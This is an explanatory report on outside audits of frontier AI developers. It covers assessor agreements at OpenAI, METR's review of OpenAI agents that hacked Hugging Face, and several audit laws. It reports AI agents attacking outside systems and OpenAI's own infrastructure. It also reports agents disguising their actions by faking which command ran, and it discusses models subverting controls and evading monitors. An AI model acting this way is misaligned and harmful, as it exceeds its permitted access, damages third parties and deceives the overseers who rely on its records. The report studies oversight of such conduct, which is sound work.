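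| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, selected models and records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of the monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
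| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, with rewards for success. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and the monitors' records. That should let it look for failures the monitors missed. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, with access to information on how test results affect release decisions.

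Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

How well a reviewer can test the claim about internal use depends on which records it gets. Suppose models made 50 attempts and the monitors flagged 40. A reviewer who saw only flagged behaviour would miss the other ten. If those ten were scattered among a million transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. To test the claim properly, Apollo would need to search the unflagged records too.

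Apollo's terms, which Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz describe, are easiest to judge next to METR's at Anthropic:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Records | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
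| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | What OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Staff | Can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
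| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The greatest difference is that METR can investigate unexpected findings, while Apollo would first have to persuade OpenAI to widen the agreement. For example, if METR's team notices while studying one risk that engineers skipped a test for another, it can look into that too. One advantage of Apollo's narrow question is that readers will know exactly which four claims it tested. Apollo also plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

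OpenAI also has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless Apollo can confirm it independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is partly sensible, because an engineer may misremember or guess, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But it also lets the company decide whether the public hears what an employee said. Readers can learn only a little from a refusal unless they know how often the company refuses. Suppose a fifth of the statements Apollo wants to publish are embarrassing, and OpenAI declines to attest to 60% of those and, for reasons of secrecy, to 10% of the harmless ones. Then 60% of the statements it declined to attest to would be embarrassing. Apollo could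 help readers by reporting how many attestations it asked for and how many it got.

### Does this keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says the access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

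Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, calls METR's part extremely narrow. OpenAI says in a footnote that the scope is smaller than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

To explain its limits, OpenAI says it developed the rules with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It adds that the field has no standard rules for this work yet. It also calls these projects a first phase and argues that different investigations need different kinds of access. Some require long visits to sensitive systems, while others can use a released model or public documents.

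Those reasons justify having limits, and some of them justify these particular limits. An evaluator studying alignment tests for six weeks doesn't need to see everything. But Altman promised employee-level access, and the agreements as they stand don't fulfil that pledge, because they let six people examine an agreed list of records. If the later phases widen the scope and let assessors choose whom to interview, the agreements will look like a cautious start.

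### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows how such terms work in practice. Two METR researchers and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened instead.

After the first visit, the reviewers raised questions in a report about how OpenAI had put together the records it gave them. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to answer these and run more experiments. In their second report, the reviewers pointed out that the records were still incomplete. They returned on 15 and 16 August and received a fuller set of transcripts.

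The late records corrected at least one misunderstanding. The reviewers had thought "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, referred to a stage in one of their projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. If the review had ended on schedule, they might have published the mistake.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the reviewers back twice, and METR says the broader records greatly improved the report. But the reviewers could ask for the missing transcripts only because they had noticed that the first set was incomplete. Such gaps would be easier to find if the company gave reviewers a list of every set of records it holds on the first day.

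Even complete records can mislead. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised its actions by making it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases METR saw were small, but because agents can do this, a reviewer of AI agents sometimes needs a second record that the agents couldn't alter, however honest the company is.

The review covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI and the reviewers published their reports on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's report and 91 for the reviewers'. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and weren't asked to confirm it, so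 their report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

OpenAI had agreed that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of their report quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in public, to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. Paraphrases preserve the gist, but much of the report is about why the agents acted as they did, and readers judging motives would rather have the agents' own words.

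In an unusual footnote, METR says it was aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This awareness affected judgement calls it made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It stands by its substantive conclusions and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

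Few reviewers would admit this, and the admission makes METR more believable. It also confirms Chowdhury's worry about leverage, even though OpenAI paid no fee and apparently made no threat. The reviewers were protecting future access for everyone, which is a better motive than protecting a contract, but it softens the wording in the same way, and readers can't tell which sentences were affected.

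A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after sufficiently severe incidents. METR was much more positive about its access and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both can be right, since the access was generous for a voluntary arrangement, but an investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have had to worry about being invited back.

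### Three dismissals

OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's review. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether that justified dismissing them.

The three researchers say OpenAI is unwilling to let outsiders see enough. They say the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants, and that it is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given what Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

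Both accounts could be true. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule by telling a reviewer something the public needed to know, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly when the information is embarrassing. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, if either did.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful around reviewers. Suppose ten engineers know about a fault, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an outside team. The team then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals reduce each engineer's chance to 5%, the team's chance falls to 40%.

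The open letter's demand for protection from retaliation should therefore cover employees as well as evaluators. Setting a clear rule before the review begins would help both the company and its staff. Anthropic's rule is that staff can tell METR what they would tell a colleague unless it falls into a listed category, which is much easier for a nervous engineer to follow than a duty to judge what is appropriate. Private interviews would help too, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of an observer who might report it. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams.

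### Who should decide what stays secret?

AI companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. A reviewer who has seen a company's training methods can't forget them when visiting a competitor. Hackers also target reviewers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But some precautions would make a shared reviewer less useful. The companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Teams of six at four developers would then need 24 different people, about half of METR's full-time staff. METR's team at Anthropic is already isolated from the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic, but METR experts outside the team can't help when the six get stuck, and lessons learned at one company may not reach another.

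The harder disputes are about information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, such as how much computing power went into a model. Neither the developer nor the reviewer can be expected to strike the right balance alone. Suppose publishing a passage would be worth $300,000 in total to the thousand parties and cost the developer $50,000 in lost advantage. The developer would redact it, because it bears the cost and gets little of the benefit. If the cost were $5 million, the passage should stay secret, but a reviewer who bore none of that cost might still want to publish it.

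Listing the permitted redactions beforehand, as Anthropic does, limits the damage from the developer's bias. An independent referee could limit it further, and could check a random sample rather than every redaction. If a report had 100 redactions, 20 of them improper, a random check of ten would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The developer would have to let one more party see the secrets, so a government institute that already handles classified information might be the easiest choice.

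The reviewer, like the developer, should want to withhold information that could help someone build a weapon or break into the developer's systems, because the harm from publishing it would fall on the public, whom the review is supposed to protect. But a developer may describe an embarrassing weakness as a security matter. Repairing the weakness usually removes the security reason for withholding it, so the reviewer could publish the details after a fixed delay unless the developer showed that they were still dangerous.

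### Certifying evidence that readers can't see

A reviewer can sometimes confirm a fact without revealing the details. Anthropic's 2025 argument about sabotage relied partly on its new models being similar to earlier ones that had caused no serious trouble. When METR reviewed the argument, Anthropic privately told METR how much more computing power it had effectively used for the newer models. The public never got the number, but METR could consider whether the number was consistent with the argument and whether leaving it out was appropriate.

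A reviewer can also describe what a published report leaves out. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked about the redactions. Sato, replying for METR, said they covered additional details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report, and that none of these affected METR's conclusions. His list gave away no secrets and took three lines, so there is little excuse for publishing a redacted report without one.

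The statement that redactions didn't affect the reviewer's conclusion is useful, but it doesn't establish that they wouldn't have affected a reader's. In its report on four companies, METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its findings about risk, and it acknowledges that the report omits interesting supporting details without a note. An insurer might have found some of those details important for a question METR wasn't asking.

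A report can also have no redactions and still leave out much of the evidence, because a company doesn't have to black out what it never included. METR found no redactions it had to comment on in the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. But that section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Reviewers should therefore say how much of the important evidence is private, as well as how much of the text the company removed.

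A developer's attestation is weaker than a reviewer's certification. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR could report this assurance, and OpenAI would look bad if it turned out to be false, but nobody outside OpenAI had compared the two sets of results. A report should make clear whether the reviewer saw the evidence or only accepted the company's word.

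Computer scientists are working on tools that reduce the need for trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company show mathematically that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without being able to copy it. Charnock and colleagues expect both to help, but think they need to become easier to operate and more efficient on very large computations. The tools also work only for precise statements. A company might one day prove that it trained a model on a particular set of data, but somebody would still have to judge whether the data was safe to use.

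## What makes developers act on the findings?

When a reviewer finds that a safeguard doesn't work, only the developer can repair it, and the developer may decide that the repair costs too much or would delay a release.

Suppose the repair costs $1 million and is worth $10,000 to each of a thousand business customers. The developer makes $5,000 a year from each customer, so over a year it would rather pay for the repair than lose more than 200 of them. Switching suppliers costs a customer $3,000. If 300 customers were about to leave, the developer would repair the safeguard, and each of the 300 would consider that worth $3,000. But a single departure costs the developer only $5,000 and will almost never change its decision, so each customer does better by staying and hoping that 201 others leave. The free-riding that kept the parties from buying a review therefore returns after publication,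 even if somebody gave them the review for free.

Some people will react anyway because they benefit directly. A customer whose product would suffer from the fault gets the full benefit of switching, whatever other customers do. An investor who expects a bad report to hurt profits will sell to avoid a loss. These reactions can be strong, but they depend on how the fault affects the customer's business or the developer's profits. A company that uses a model to answer billing questions, for example, loses nothing if a report finds that the model helps people make biological weapons.

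### Consequences that don't depend on volunteers

If a developer breaches a legal duty, a public official is paid to punish the developer and doesn't need many customers to join in. The official may be slow, short of staff or reluctant to upset an important company. But if the official acts, a review can supply evidence that would otherwise be hard to get.

A developer can also publish a promise not to release a model until a named reviewer confirms, for example, that its filters stop 95% of a set of attacks. If the filters fall short, nobody has to find the courage to stop a release that everyone is waiting for, because going ahead would require somebody to waive a published rule, which is more embarrassing than staying silent. The promise is weak if the developer can quietly rewrite it, or if it requires only "adequate" safeguards. It also puts more pressure on the reviewer, whose verdict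 can delay a release worth $100 million.

Insurance premiums give a developer a reason to fix faults without anyone having to decide to punish it. In the earlier insurance example, a fault added $10 million a year to the expected cost of accidents. An insurer that covered the whole loss would raise the annual premium by about that much, so the developer would spend $1 million on the repair. This incentive disappears if the policy excludes AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

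They also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. A purchasing rule can bind every department, so no official has to choose between a cheaper model and a better-audited one. If a contract brings a developer $50 million in profit and lets the government stop paying until the developer repairs a serious fault, a repair that costs $1 million is an easy decision. But the developer might repair only the version it sells to the government, and a ministry that relies on the model every day won't want to suspend it.

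Liability gives each victim a personal reason to sue, because those who win keep the damages. Suppose a fault causes $20 million of harm a year on average, and victims can prove what caused it in a quarter of cases. The developer can expect to pay $5 million a year, which is still more than the repair would cost. The threat of lawsuits is much weaker if a million people lose $20 each, since hardly anyone would sue over $20 unless lawyers could combine the claims. The threat also stops growing once the damages exceed what the company can pay.

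A review strengthens victims' claims against a developer, because a developer that was warned in writing can't easily argue that it didn't know about the problem. This also gives developers a reason not to commission a review unless they have to.

### Checking whether a company keeps its own rules

Officials, insurers and judges can act more easily on a definite finding than on a reviewer's opinion that the risk seems high. Several AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, documents that set out how they will test for and respond to severe risks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a company follows its framework.

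Suppose a framework requires staff to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before anyone uses it inside the company. A reviewer can compare the date of the test with the date employees first had access. If the test came two weeks after that, the company broke its rule, even if people disagree about how dangerous the model was.

The proposal lets the company choose who does the review, what information the reviewer can use, how the reviewer judges compliance, what outsiders learn, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. For each choice it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a company could start with a modest review and still let the result delay a release.

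GovAI researchers expect such reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also list drawbacks, including the extra expense and the risk of leaks and reputational damage, which they think practices from other industries can partly reduce. Reputational damage hurts the company, but it is also much of the reason a bad finding has any effect. A company that shows the result only to its board avoids both the damage and most of the pressure to act. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

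A more basic weakness is that a company can comply perfectly with a poor framework. Penalties for departing from the framework also give the company a reason to commit to less. Suppose it has a 95% chance of keeping any one commitment. It then has a 36% chance of keeping all of them if it makes 20, but a 77% chance if it makes five. The company could therefore do no more safety work and still improve its results by deleting 15 commitments. So compliance reviews need either a minimum standard for frameworks or a second review of whether the framework is good enough.

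### Two developers who rely on each other's care

Developers are principals too, because an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. A developer may also want to be careful and yet fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. Suppose two firms each decide whether to be careful or to hurry before a release. One firm's payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on what both do:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
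|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Firm hurries | 3 | 2 |

Each firm does best by copying the other. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care pays 4*p* on average and hurrying pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Care is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3. Two firms that would both prefer to be careful can therefore end up hurrying because neither is sure enough of the other. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*.

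A rival's promise to be careful doesn't help much, because a firm that plans to hurry would make the same promise. Its payoff is 3 if the other firm is careful and only 2 if it isn't, so it wants the other firm to be careful. A reviewer who doesn't share that interest is easier to believe.

Suppose each firm starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the other is careful. The careful reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60% of deficient safety programmes and wrongly faults 5% of sound ones, then gives the rival a clean report. The chance that the rival is careful rises to

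(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 70%,

which is just enough for care to pay. If half of all reviewers were idle, and the firm couldn't tell which kind had examined its rival, the figure would be about 58% and the firm would hurry. Each firm also has to see the other's report before it is too late to slow down, so a report that stays inside one company can't do this job.

More rivals make reassurance harder. If one hurrying firm is enough to spoil the outcome for the careful ones, each of three rivals must have about an 87% chance of being careful for there to be a two-thirds chance that all three are. A single developer that no reviewer can get access to, perhaps because it is in another country, could cancel the reassurance from good reports on the others.

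Now suppose that being first is worth more, so a firm that hurries while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 3. Hurrying then gives an expected 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful, whatever *p* is. Even a firm that is certain its rival is careful does better by hurrying. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both firms hurry and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both were careful. Even a perfectly honest review won't change what the firms do unless a firm loses something when its review is bad.

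If a bad report brings a penalty of *P*, a firm that hurries can expect to lose 0.6*P*. A careful firm can expect to lose 0.05*P*, because the reviewer sometimes faults sound work. Hurrying thus adds 0.55*P* to a firm's expected loss. It also gains the firm 1 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival hurries, so *P* has to be about 1.8 to cancel the first gain and about 3.6 to cancel the second. A penalty between these two figures turns the second game into something like the first, where each firm will be careful if it trusts the other to be. A larger penalty makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

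Nobody knows which game AI developers are in, and it could change from one release to the next. A few weeks' lead may be worth little while several companies sell similar models, but it could be worth a great deal if the first company to automate its own research expected to pull away from the rest.

### What the rules required in late 2026

Existing and proposed rules range from voluntary promises to fines and orders to stop using a model:

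| Rule | Who is covered | Who picks the reviewer | What is published | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | The company | No public report required | A board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem |
| California SB 813 (law) | AI companies that choose to take part | The company | Verifiers report yearly on their methods and funding, not on each audit | No automatic penalty; an audit can count as evidence in court |
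| California AB 1405 (law) | AI auditors | Left to whoever commissions the audit | Details of registered auditors; the audit report goes to the audited company | The act's own sanctions fall on auditors who break its rules |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers | The developer | Audit results, under the act's publication rules | A serious departure from the framework is evidence of a breach of the law |
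| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (law and voluntary code) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the EU's AI Office | Demands for changes, restriction or recall of the model, and fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending | The developer; the largest must pick a licensed verifier | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Fines for breaches, and emergency orders if a catastrophe is imminent |

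In every row where a company undergoes a review, the company can choose its reviewer. None of these rules includes the random assignment that helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, and an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing.

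Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is a voluntary agreement rather than a law. A voluntary agreement might be enough in an assurance game, where each firm wants to be careful if the others are. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals may never get the reassurance they need. In a prisoner's dilemma, the Accord would do even less, because it has no penalty for breaking a promise.

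An engineer who can't persuade a manager to delay a release might still persuade a committee of directors that has promised to get faults repaired. But directors usually put the company's interests first, and the company won't bear all of the harm.

The signatories acknowledge that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so its report would be due in early February 2027.

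### California: rules mainly for the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for *independent verification organisations*, auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one to develop or sell AI. Auditors can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. The state has until January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for the designation and how they can lose it.

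A voluntary audit mainly gives companies some help in court. AI Frontiers describes an earlier version of SB 813 that would have let developers earn a shield against lawsuits by meeting an accredited body's standards. Under the law Newsom signed, a company's audit to a recognised standard is relevant in a case about harm but doesn't settle it. Connecticut is trying something similar in a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.

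Dropping the shield was sensible. A full shield would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but it would also have removed the threat of damages when the verifier had missed something. The weaker version keeps that threat, but careful companies have the most to gain from volunteering, and a company that expects a bad report can choose not to ask for one.

AB 1405 requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody can sell a covered audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules or refer the case to the attorney general. The law gives auditors more to lose from dishonest work, but it doesn't require AI companies to act on what auditors find.

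The legislature also weakened one of the law's protections. An earlier draft, preserved with the final one in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The law as passed bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It still has a general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence. But an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later has a reason to audit it leniently, and it is hard to prove that an auditor has that hope.

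### Illinois: audits become a duty

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The annual audits begin in 2028.

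DLA Piper (2026) finds the Illinois law very similar to those of California and New York, apart from the audits. All three require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but Illinois also requires an outside auditor to check whether they do. Because following the framework is a legal duty, an auditor who finds a serious departure has found evidence that the developer broke the law. This gives developers a reason to act on the findings even if no customer threatens to leave.

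LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing results. The law also gives employees confidential ways to report safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These measures could help an auditor as much as access to documents does if they make engineers more willing to mention skipped tests.

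SB 315 still has the weakness of every compliance review. The auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so the result depends on how much the developer promised.

### The European Union: a regulator that can order changes

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

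The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to use independent evaluators as well as run their own tests, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few reviewers, but a company could abuse it by not looking very hard.

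The company sends detailed reports on its models to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and publishes summaries where necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint experts to examine a model, demand that the provider reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. A fine that grows with turnover is harder for a large company to ignore than a fixed one. Whether developers take these new powers seriously will depend on how willing the Commission is to use them.

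### The FRONTIER Act: from finding to order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, sets out the most detailed path from a finding to a consequence. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July, and it was still before House committees in September.

Its audit duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
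|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Reviewer | Any competent third party without a financial interest | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Question | Does the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

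Both tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Very large developers face both kinds of review. The bill would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder to pass an audit by promising very little.

A large developer can pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether these rules exclude a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

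For very large developers, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company can't suppress it. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company files this opinion with the department and publishes a redacted version of the report. Certain officials can ask the department to review a redaction they think goes too far. The department can order an extra assessment to check earlier findings.

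A developer that doesn't respond could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. But the bill doesn't directly fine a developer that replies on time and declines to make the repair. The department would write the rules on when corrective action is compulsory, so the pressure on such a developer would depend largely on how strict those rules were.

The standard for judging safeguards is also weaker than it may sound, because safeguards are acceptable whenever a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion and the expected harm from catastrophes is $10 billion. The model would pass even if a $1 million repair could cut that harm to $5 billion. A better test would also require the developer to have made every repair that was worth its cost.

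The bill does give verifiers a good reason to report faults. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That may persuade small organisations to take on the work, but victims couldn't recover anything from a verifier that was merely careless.

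A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary can renew only after a new finding. A developer that disobeys could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

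In the two-firm game, a penalty works only if it outweighs the gain from hurrying. Suppose a developer breaks its framework to release a model a month early and earns an extra $10 million a day in profit. Fines of $1 million a day for thirty days would total at most $30 million, too little to deter a developer that stands to gain $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, which is a stronger threat because it would stop the early release if the court acted in time.

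State attorneys general who opt in could sue too, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on one federal administration. But states would lose the power to impose new audit duties on AI developers. Trahan's office names Illinois SB 315 among the laws this clause is aimed at. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.
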